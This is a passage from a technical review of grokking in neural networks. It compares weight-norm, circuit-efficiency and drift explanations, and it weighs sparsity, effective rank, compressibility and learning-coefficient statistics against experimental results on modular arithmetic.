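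One of their own networks, which predicted a property of molecules, grokked with no weight decay, although the formula gives an infinite delay in that case. They infer that training must have some other regularising effect.

If networks generalise when they reach a critical norm, the norm at that moment should be about the same in every run. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that it agrees to within a few percent across runs with the same architecture, optimiser, task size and weight decay. At a weight decay of 3, varying the step size tenfold changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The norm was higher at lower weight decay, about 55 at 1 and about 63 at 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found a wider spread of 14.5% across five models.

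The dependence on weight decay is hard to reconcile with a threshold, because a norm below which general solutions become available should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The measured norms may just reflect the level at which weight decay and the loss balance. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the networks grokked near the bottom of the norm's decline, where the norm hardly changes. It would therefore take similar values whether grokking began early or late.

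### Two circuits with different costs

Two networks with the same weight norm can produce very different logits. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows, even after the network answers every training example correctly. The loss gradient therefore pushes the weight norm up while weight decay pushes it down, and an efficient circuit ends up stronger because it produces larger logits for the same norm.

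Suppose a network contains a general circuit and a memorising circuit, each with an adjustable strength. On a training example, both add their strength to the logit of the correct answer. On a test example, the general circuit still does this, but the memorising circuit adds its strength to the logit of a wrong answer. At strength 1, the general circuit has a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit has a norm of 2. The table compares four ways of producing a training logit of 10. The last two columns give the squared norm, which weight decay penalises.

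| General strength | Memorising strength | Lead of the correct test answer | Squared norm, one layer | Squared norm, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 400 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 125 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

All four networks have the same training loss. With one layer, a circuit's norm grows in proportion to its strength. The squared norm is then lowest when each circuit's strength is inversely proportional to the square of the norm it needs per unit of strength. Here that makes the general circuit four times as strong as the memorising one, so the network keeps a little of the memorising circuit. With two layers, the logits depend on the product of two sets of weights, so doubling the weights makes a circuit four times as strong. The network with the lowest norm then has no memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues also find that either outcome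 is possible, depending on how the norm grows with strength. In both columns, the norm starts to fall well before the test answer becomes correct, which happens when the general circuit becomes the stronger one.

Efficiency does not explain why the network memorises first, so Varma and colleagues assume that the general circuit is slower to learn. In their simulation with two adjustable circuits, the general circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one while the total norm fell. Test loss never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, so there was no grokking. They set the slow start by hand, though, and leave open what causes it in real networks.

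### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that the relative efficiency of the two circuits depends on the amount of training data. A circuit that computes the rule already handles any new example, so the norm it needs to produce given logits should stay the same as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need a larger norm for the same logits. Memorising should therefore require less norm than computing the rule for very small training sets and more for large ones. At some critical size in between, the two circuits should be equally efficient.

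Varma and colleagues measured the norm that networks needed to produce logits of a given size on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm for the same logits as the training set grew. In networks that got more than 95% of their logits from the waves of the general algorithm, the norm needed did not depend on the size of the training set. It varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

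If a network that has grokked is trained further on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising needs a smaller weight norm than generalising, so the network should lose its general solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The drop came at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. They had also predicted this, because stronger decay penalises both circuits alike. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

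These networks left a solution that still fitted every remaining training example. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but these networks had no new examples to train on. Fitting the data and computing the rule is evidently not enough to keep a network at a solution, so something else in training must favour one solution over another.

The theory allows, but doesn't require, the two circuits to coexist near the critical size and give middling test accuracy, which is called semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, about 12 to 16% of the table, and at least six ended in this state. One network they show settled at a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also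 have generalised fully with longer training, so it is unclear whether the mixture is ever permanent.

### The drift along the zero-loss set

Circuit efficiency describes which solution weight decay favours, but not the path the network takes to it. Two mathematical results from 2025 describe the path. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study training in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow

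$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w.$$

Here $F$ is the training loss and $\nabla F$ its gradient. They prove that the path of the weights separates into two phases as $\lambda$ approaches zero. In the fast phase, the weights move as they would without weight decay until they reach a set of points where $\nabla F = 0$. In a network large enough to fit its data, this is normally the zero-loss set. The slow phase begins after a time of about $1/\lambda$. The weights then drift along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. When $\lambda$ is small, halving it makes the drift take twice as long but leaves its route nearly unchanged.

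Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches nearly the same conclusion and illustrates it with a two-weight model. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but only (1, 1) adds correctly in general. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights move within about ten training steps to roughly (0, 2), where the training loss is almost zero. They then take a few hundred steps to move along the line of solutions to roughly (1, 1).

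The time scale follows from a short calculation. Every point on the line has the form $(1-s,\ 1+s)$, with a squared norm of $2 + 2s^2$. Weight decay shrinks $s$ at the rate $\lambda$, so

$$s(t) = s(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

For the test sum 3 + 1, the model predicts $4 - 2s$. The prediction is 2 at (0, 2), where $s = 1$. It reaches 3.8 after a time of $2.3/\lambda$, when $s$ has fallen to 0.1.

Musat proves that weight decay also drives the drift in larger models. With small enough weight decay, a network that has fitted its data stays arbitrarily close to the zero-loss set. Near the set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss pushes the weights back towards the set, while weight decay causes nearly all the movement along it.

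Both results assume vanishing weight decay, infinitely small steps and a smooth network. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, that the solutions form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction away from that surface. Musat assumes squared-error loss, a network that has already fitted the data exactly, and at least as many weights as there are output values to fit. Neither result applies to cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero, so the weights can keep growing once a network classifies all its training data correctly. The theorems therefore don't cover the transformers of Nanda and colleagues or the networks in which Varma and colleagues found ungrokking.

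The experiments agree with the theory, including some that break its assumptions. Boursier and colleagues saw the two phases in a network with 100 ReLU neurons, even though ReLU is not smooth. Musat took a network that adds modulo 37 and replaced ordinary training with the predicted drift of the first layer. At every step, he set the second layer to fit the training data exactly, which kept the training loss at zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first layer developed the familiar waves. Reducing the norm within the zero-loss set was therefore enough to produce the general solution in this network.

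Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem does not imply any improvement in test loss, and the two-weight model shows why. Suppose the rule behind the training example were "double the first number", which needs the weights (2, 0). The example, the path and the fall in the norm would be the same, and the model would still end at (1, 1), which is wrong for this rule. The norm falls during the slow phase whether or not the network generalises, so a falling norm indicates progress towards the general solution only if that solution has smaller weights than the memorising one.

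### The weights that the training data leave free

Some of the norm belongs to weights that the network needs to fit its training data, and this part cannot fall to zero. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measure only the rest. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each training logit changes in response to a tiny change in each weight. A small change $v$ with $Jv = 0$ leaves all the training logits as they were, to first order. If $P$ projects the weights onto all such directions, the null-space norm is

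$$q = \|Pw\|.$$

In Musat's model, the prediction for the training example is $w_1 + w_2$, so the only free direction is (1, −1). At (0, 2), the part of the weights along this direction is (−1, 1), which gives $q = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. At (1, 1), $q$ is zero. The full norm falls only from 2 to 1.41, because fitting the example requires a norm of at least 1.41.

The loss gradient has no component in the free directions, so under ordinary training weight decay should gradually remove the weight there. A learning rule (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) that departs from the true gradient can keep some weight in those directions. If the rule differs from the true gradient by a constant vector $b$ and the free directions stay fixed, $q$ levels off at $\|Pb\|/\lambda$ instead of falling to zero.

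Sager and colleagues used this to compare learning rules on addition modulo 31. Their networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and train on 60% of the pairs. They measured nine configurations with three random seeds each. Some configurations use the ordinary gradient or rescale it (credit equalisation does this for each neuron), while others replace it or add a random push. Five configurations grokked in every seed, and the other four only memorised. The table shows the final values of $q$, averaged over seeds.

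| Measure | Networks that grok | Networks that only memorise |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ at epoch 300 | At most 22.0 | At least 27.7 |
| Full norm at epoch 300 | At most 42.2 | At least 41.3 |
| $q$ at epoch 15,000 | 5.3 to 8.5 | 26 to 135 |
| Full norm at epoch 15,000 | 13.1 to 26.7 | 35.6 to 150 |

At epoch 300, all 27 networks had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. The null-space norm, unlike the full norm, already separated the networks that would grok from those that would not. However, all three seeds of each configuration had the same outcome, so $q$ may have reflected the learning rule rather than the individual network's progress.

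Sager and colleagues checked this by varying one setting within a rule, with five seeds per setting. The table shows the results for the ordinary gradient at different strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay | $q$ at epoch 300 | Seeds that grok | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 31.3 | 5 of 5 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 5 of 5 | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | Training data not fitted | 16.2% |

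Networks with a weight decay of 0.0001 grokked even though their $q$ at epoch 300 was higher than that of some networks that only memorised under other rules. Networks that could not fit their training data had the lowest $q$.

Another set of runs mixed the true gradient with a fixed random push in varying proportions. A larger share of the true gradient gave a lower $q$ and a higher final test accuracy. But some networks grokked with $q$ as high as 24.9 at epoch 300, while others failed to grok with $q$ as low as 18.6. At any one setting, $q$ differed by only about 0.1 between seeds, and these differences did not consistently match the outcomes. So $q$ changes with the training settings much as the theory of weight decay predicts, but it does not indicate which network will grok.

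The rescaling of neurons described earlier also changes $q$, although it changes none of the network's answers. For a single neuron with a positive incoming weight $u$ and a positive outgoing weight $v$,

$$q = \frac{|u^2 - v^2|}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}}.$$

$q$ is about 4 when $u = 4$ and $v = 0.25$, and zero when both weights are 1. A fall in $q$ can therefore come partly from the weights within each neuron becoming more balanced.

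### Grokking while the norm grows

Other networks grok while their weight norm rises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found this on modular arithmetic without weight decay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction, where the norm rose continuously. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, Golechha (2024) saw similar behaviour on handwritten digits with a modified loss.

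Kumar and colleagues explain the delay without referring to the norm. In what they call lazy training, a network keeps its initial internal features and fits the data much as a linear model would, whereas in rich training the features change. A network groks if it starts out lazy, with features that suit the task badly, and only later learns better ones. It also needs enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that test loss follows training loss from the start.

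Mehendale and Chopra provide a more detailed counterexample. Their small network with squared-error loss reached its onset at step 12,700 on average without weight decay and at step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. If shrinking weights determined the timing, the stronger decay should have made the onset much earlier, since decay of this strength, acting alone, would reduce a weight to about a quarter of its size over 13,400 steps. At their usual weight decay of 0.01, the norm of the first weight matrix grew during training. It was about 158 at the start, and in three runs that they examined further, it averaged 726 at step 20,000, after the networks had generalised, and 1,040 at step 100,000.

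The result also contradicts Boursier and colleagues, who wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur without weight decay in regression, where a network learns to match numerical targets. Mehendale and Chopra's network groks without weight decay when trained with squared error, the standard loss for regression.

A defender of the norm account can reply that this network doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. Mehendale and Chopra say Musat's result doesn't cover it, because late in training their optimiser behaves like gradient descent with a very large step size. When they continued the three runs from step 20,000 with a much smaller effective step size, the norm fell from 726 to 658. Training accuracy was also only 97.8% at step 8,000 and reached 100% while test accuracy was rising. The network had not yet settled on the zero-loss set, so the training loss could still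 have been driving it towards the general solution.

A rising norm is also compatible with circuit efficiency, which concerns the norm needed for a given logit. In the one-layer example, a purely memorising network has a norm of 20 at a logit of 10, while a purely general network has a norm of 30 at a logit of 30. The general network has larger weights even though its circuit is twice as efficient. Without weight decay, larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, so the norm should grow whichever circuit is taking over. A fair test would compare the norm at equal logits. This reply is less convincing for squared error, which pulls the outputs towards fixed targets.

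Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent also has a regularising effect, which adds to that of weight decay. This would explain why many networks still grok without weight decay but take longer. Mehendale and Chopra's network, however, groks just as soon without it, which fits this account only if the other effect is almost entirely responsible for grokking there. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear. If an effect other than weight decay can move a network to the general solution while the norm rises, we can't tell whether that solution is forming from the direction of the norm during the plateau.

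## Sparsity, rank and compressibility of the weights

The weight norm measures the total size of the weights, while some other statistics measure how that total is distributed, whatever its size. They show whether a few weights, waves or directions make up most of a matrix or all contribute about equally. Memorised answers have no pattern, so a network should need many independent numbers to store them, but a network that adds by rotation needs only the sines and cosines of a few frequencies. If the general solution replaces the memorising one, the weights should therefore become simpler in some sense, and a researcher could track this change without first analysing the finished network.

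"Simpler" has several meanings, however, and two statistics can rank the same matrices in opposite orders.

### Sparsity

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequal a list of sizes is. For $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in increasing order, none of them negative,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the numbers in a list are equal and approaches 1 when one number in a long list makup nearly the whole total. For 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97 it is 0.72, just below the maximum of 0.75 for four numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied it to frequencies, but one can also apply it to the sizes of the individual weights.

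The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, does a similar job for a single neuron. If $c_1, \dots, c_D$ are the components of the neuron's weights in the Fourier basis, then

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}.$$

A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally has an IPR of $(1+1)/(1+1)^2 = 1/2$. A neuron that spreads its weights evenly over all $D$ components has an IPR of $1/D$. Random weights are never perfectly even, so their IPR is higher. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks it is about 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.01 for an even spread over 97 components.

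In theory, a network that has generalised should have values near 1/2. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that solve modular addition in a simple network. These weights are periodic waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer. The paper's trained networks reached 100% test accuracy before their weights had become fully periodic.

### Effective rank

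A matrix with no small entries can still do something simple. Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each respond to one pattern in the input and produce one pattern in the output. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of these pieces, and researchers call the patterns singular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

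Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while four with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18. The ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero singular value, is 4 in both cases.

The table compares two 4 × 4 matrices. The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Matrix | Gini coefficient of the entries | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen entries equal to 1 | 0 | 1 |
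| Identity | 0.75 | 4 |

An identity matrix is sparser than a matrix of ones but has higher rank, so sparsity and rank can disagree about which matrix is simpler. Addition by rotation should produce weights of low rank, because each frequency needs only two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A transformer with five key frequencies could therefore need only about ten strong directions per matrix.

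Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the effective rank unchanged, so the effective rank is not just another measure of the weight norm. But it can change under the rescaling of neurons described earlier, which does not affect the network's output. Suppose the incoming weights of two neurons form the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has an effective rank of 2. Doubling the weights into one neuron and halving the weights out of it lowers the effective rank of this matrix to 1.89.

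### Compressed description length

A natural measure of a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints a thousand 1s can be very short, but for a thousand random digits there is usually no program much shorter than the digits themselves. This length can't be computed in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues applied this approach to a network's weights in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024).

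Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because much of what they store is noise from the random starting values and from training. The size of such a file hardly changed over a run. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first remove detail that the network can do without:

1. Replace each weight matrix by its strongest singular directions, where this saves space.
2. Round every number to a multiple of a fixed step.
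3. Compute the training loss, and reject the attempt if the loss has changed by 1 or more.
4. Compress the remaining numbers with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs and rounding steps, and keep the smallest file.

A matrix with 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 entries, or about 2.1 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. Keeping 13 directions takes 13 × (128 + 512) = 8,320 numbers. If these lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to multiples of 0.25 leaves nine possible values, so each number takes about 3.2 bits. The description is then about 26,000 bits long before compression with bzip2.

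Allowing the loss to change by 1 is lenient, because a network with a training loss near zero could get worse until it gave the correct answer a probability of only about 37%. DeMoss and colleagues tried other limits and found the same pattern over training.

In transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the description length rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their description length stayed high. The effective rank also fell during generalisation in the regularised networks and stayed near its maximum in the others.

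These negative controls are weaker than they seem, because they differ from the other runs in regularisation as well as in outcome. DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks in their main plots with weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on the logarithm of the effective rank. All three could make the weights more compressible regardless of what the network had learned. A better control would use the same regularisation on data with no rule to learn, such as data with shuffled answers.

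The result also depends on how well the method compresses. With rounding alone, the descriptions were about twice as long, and the rise and fall no longer stood out in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore mean that the compression is too crude.

DeMoss and colleagues connect description length to a theorem that limits how far test error can exceed training error. The limit is tighter for shorter descriptions and larger training sets. None of their networks had a description short enough for the theorem to guarantee anything, so the theorem motivates the measure but doesn't explain why these networks generalise.

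### The local learning coefficient

A solution can also be simple in the sense that many nearby weight settings work about as well. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A lower value means a flatter loss around the solution.

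In a model with two weights and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the other weight does not matter, they form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10. For a quadratic loss that curves upward in all $d$ dimensions, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of weights.

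Rescaling neurons changes the norm and the effective rank but not the coefficient. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use the coefficient to compare solutions that fit the training data equally well. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to weight settings given the data, the solution with the lower coefficient becomes the more probable one as the data grow. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a general one with a lower coefficient. They point out that this comparison ranks the solutions but does not determine when training will move from one to the other.

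They also derive a formula for the coefficient in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. On addition modulo $p$, each neuron has $3p$ weights and contributes $(3p-1)/2$ to the coefficient, because rescaling makes one weight redundant. A network with 128 neurons and $p = 97$ would have a coefficient of 18,560, just under half its 37,248 weights. If the solution needed only 64 distinct neurons, the coefficient would be 9,280. Under this formula, a large drop in the coefficient therefore requires redundant neurons.

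For most trained networks, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings near the solution. Cullen and colleagues report that such estimates, made from the training data alone, track the onset of generalisation.

### When the effective rank falls

Several groups had seen the effective rank fall around the time test accuracy jumped. Because the jump comes after memorisation, one can't tell from a single run whether the timing of the fall tracks the jump or memorisation. Mehendale and Chopra separated the two by training many networks on addition modulo 97 and comparing runs with early and late onsets.

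| | Transformer | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One layer, 512 neurons | One hidden layer, 128 neurons that square their input |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Pairs used for training | 30% | 35% |
| Weight decay | 1 | 0.01 |
| Length of training | 25,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Interval between measurements | 250 steps | 500 steps |
| Runs that grokked | 29 of 30 | 15 of 15 |
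| Negative controls | 7 runs that memorised without reaching the onset | 5 runs on shuffled answers |

For the transformer, they chose their measure of timing using the first 15 seeds and trained the other 15 only afterwards, so they could not have adjusted the measure to fit the held-out seeds.

All the transformers memorised their training data within 250 steps, but the onset varied from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The timing of the fall in effective rank closely matched the onset. If the fall had followed memorisation, it should have come at a similar step in every run. In the matrix that leads into the neurons, the fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. The average was 850 steps in the held-out seeds and 964 in the others.

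These figures leave out the first 4,000 steps, when the loss of the random starting weights could be mistaken for early progress. This weight decay shrinks those weights to 2% of their original size in that time. Because random weights point in all directions, this alone lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later groks.

The later fall in effective rank began an average of 1,888 steps before the onset, but test accuracy was already rising by then, so effective rank cannot be used to predict the rise. In 28 of the 29 runs, the fall began at or after the point where test accuracy first reached 10%, and test accuracy averaged 34% when the fall began.

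From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% on average in the transformers that grokked and by 15 to 23% in the seven that did not. Six of these seven also had weaker weight decay, which affects rank by itself. The seventh had the same weight decay as the runs that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15%.

Comparing runs at the same training step avoids the difference in weight decay. The table shows, for runs with a weight decay of 1, how many singular directions account for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix leading into the neurons.

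| Step | Runs before their onset | Runs after their onset | The run that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

Among networks trained for equally long, those that had generalised had far fewer directions than those that had not, so the loss of directions is part of the transition and not just an effect of long training. At step 5,000, before any run had generalised, the number of directions averaged 73.5 in the runs that would grok and was 75 in the one that would not, a difference too small to identify the run that would fail. By step 12,500, the runs that had not yet reached their onset had somewhat fewer directions than the failed run, but test accuracy was probably already rising in some of them, and one failed run is too few for a firm comparison.

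In the small network, the effective rank rose slightly from 114.6 to about 116 by the onset, then fell, reaching 104 only by step 100,000. The first noticeable drop came 6,367 steps after the onset on average. It followed the onset in all 15 runs, and in 30 more on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. In the runs on shuffled answers, the effective rank fell by only 1%.

This late fall in effective rank has little to do with finding the general solution. AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a tiny constant, and late in training the gradients are so small that the constant largely determines the step size. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000, where the effective rank was 115.1. It ended at 117.8 with a constant of $10^{-6}$, at 104.8 with the usual $10^{-8}$ and at 94.7 with $10^{-9}$. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in all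 three. Stronger weight decay also made the late fall smaller, because it limited the growth of the strongest directions.

A matrix can also have low rank because of the network's architecture. In every transformer, including those that never grokked, the matrix that forms the attention queries had only four directions, one per attention head. The network produces its answer at a single position, which always holds the equals sign, so each head needs only one query.

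### How many directions a solution uses

Another way to measure rank is to delete the weakest singular directions of a matrix until the network stops working. The fewest directions that keep it working should show how compact the solution is. Mehendale and Chopra found that this number depends on the definition of "working".

If "working" means keeping the same accuracy, the number of directions a network needs depends on its margin, the correct output's lead over the highest wrong one. If the correct output is 0.55 and the highest wrong one is 0.50, deleting a direction that lowers the correct output by 0.1 makes the answer wrong. If training later moves these outputs to 0.75 and 0.15, the same deletion leaves the answer correct, although it changes the output just as much. A network whose margin is growing will therefore appear to need fewer directions over time. To avoid this, Mehendale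 and Chopra also counted how many directions are needed to keep the outputs as a whole within 10% of their original values.

| Step (small network) | Test accuracy | Median margin | Directions that keep 99% of accuracy | Directions that keep outputs within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

The solution appears to shrink to 65 of 128 directions soon after the onset and then expand again when we count the directions needed to preserve accuracy, but it never shrinks when we count those needed to preserve the outputs. An untrained network needs 116 directions to keep its outputs within 10%, so the general solution here is no more compact than random weights.

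The squared-error loss is probably the reason, because it trains the network to output exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. This target contains all 97 Fourier components in equal amounts, so leaving out one frequency would change the outputs by about 14%. The small networks accordingly use most of the 48 available frequencies, so a general solution need not have low rank, even on modular addition.

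Networks trained from different seeds also implement this solution differently. Their strongest frequencies hardly overlap, and applying one network's output layer to another's neurons gives an accuracy of 1%. Mehendale and Chopra raised this to 96% by fitting a single rotation between the two sets of neurons. A rotation changes which entries of a matrix are large, so a statistic of individual weights can differ between networks that contain nearly the same representation.

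The transformer's final solution is compact by both ways of counting. At the end of training, the four main matrices need only 8 to 13 directions each to keep the outputs within 10%, close to what a handful of frequencies would require. Three thousand steps before the onset, they needed 27 to 53. Keeping only the strongest 13 or so directions of the matrix into the neurons preserves 99.8% of test accuracy, while keeping the same number of random directions leaves 12%.

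Mehendale and Chopra also computed versions of the restricted and excluded losses for the same transformers, using the training pairs, so the timing of changes in the measures can be compared.

| Change | Average timing relative to the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down | 1,966 steps before |
| Excluded loss halfway up | 1,026 steps before |
| Directions needed for the outputs halfway down | 862 steps before |
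| Effective rank falling fastest | 905 steps after |

The last two rows refer to the matrix into the neurons. The number of directions needed for the outputs falls at about the time the excluded loss rises. Mehendale and Chopra interpret this as the removal of memorising components, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. But even the restricted loss reaches its halfway point while test accuracy is rising, and test accuracy already averaged 16% three thousand steps before the onset.

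### Periodic neurons in networks that never generalise

The IPR starts to rise well before the onset. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether it could serve as an early warning. They used the early part of each run as a baseline and looked for the first step at which the IPR exceeded the baseline average by three standard deviations.

With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the alarm went off before the onset in all 14 transformers that grokked, with a median lead of 7,625 steps. It also went off in all seven controls. In the small network, it went off almost as soon as the baseline ended, whether that was at step 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000, so the apparent lead depended mainly on the choice of baseline. It also went off in all five runs on shuffled answers.

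The networks trained on shuffled answers are the stronger evidence, because they could never generalise and any alarm for them was false. Some of the transformer controls had reached 9 to 13% test accuracy when training stopped and might have grokked with more time, which would make their alarms early rather than false. This kind of alarm also responds to any steady drift, however small. The result rules out the first rise in IPR as a warning, but the final IPR might still differ between networks that generalise and networks that don't.

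### The same features with and without a plateau

Comparing a network before and after grokking mixes the effect of generalising with the effect of longer training. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues instead compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, using the same data, architecture and weight decay. Like Liu and colleagues, they controlled grokking by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. They counted a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time taken to fit the data.

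Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. The mean inverse participation ratio (IPR) at the end of training was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so in both cases a typical neuron used mainly one frequency. They conclude that both kinds of network learn the same features. The averages support this insofar as both kinds have periodic neurons, but networks with similar IPRs could still combine their waves differently.

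They measured compressibility by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. If $a$ is the test accuracy averaged over all pruning fractions from 0 to 1, the compressibility is

$$c = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

If a network's accuracy stayed perfect until 80% of its weights were gone, then dropped to zero, the network would have $a = 0.8$ and a compressibility of 5.

Among the networks that learned steadily, those with smaller starting weights were more compressible but had a higher training loss. Among those that grokked, the size of the starting weights made no significant difference. The most compressible steady networks could be compressed much further than the grokked ones, contrary to the idea that grokking produces an especially compact solution. However, this advantage disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues used 200 training pairs per step instead of 64, so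 it depends on how the networks are trained and is not a general property of steady learning.

With ten times the weight decay, removing 95% of the weights from some of the steady networks lowered their accuracy by 5%. The mean IPR of these very compressible networks was nearly ten times lower, so they had almost no periodic neurons left. More compressible networks also had higher Gini coefficients, so in these runs the Gini coefficient of the weights and the IPR moved in opposite directions, although both measure concentration.

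The IPR and compressibility also diverge within a single run. The IPR rises throughout the plateau, consistent with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues described. Compressibility peaks just after the plateau, at 67% above its final level, then declines while the IPR continues to rise. Compressibility also peaks in steady networks, at 50% above its final level, so the peak does not distinguish grokking from ordinary learning.

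Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relationship between compressibility and the local learning coefficient. This surprised them, since a network with many equally good settings nearby should have weights it doesn't need. One possible reason is that the coefficient describes small changes around a solution, while pruning makes large ones. A flat direction may also combine many weights, none of which can be removed individually.

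### How the statistics answer the five questions

The table applies the five questions posed at the start to each statistic. "No evidence" means that none of the studies described so far settles the question.

| Statistic | Moves before test accuracy? | Still in negative controls? | Computable without the final network? | Does changing it change the outcome? | Works on another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
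| Gini coefficient | No, rises sharply only as test loss drops | No evidence | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Fourier IPR | Yes | No | Yes, if one expects waves | No evidence | Only where the right waves are known |
| Effective rank | No | Partly, it falls much less | Yes | No | Partly, the order holds but the size of the fall varies |
| Description length | Unclear, falls during generalisation | Yes, but the controls lack regularisation | Yes | No evidence | Yes, on four arithmetic operations |
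| Pruning compressibility | No, peaks afterwards | No evidence | Yes | No evidence | The peak recurs on one other task |
| Local learning coefficient | Unclear, tracks the onset | No evidence | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |

When Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank from the start, grokking did not happen sooner. The "no" for effective rank under the fourth question is based on those experiments.

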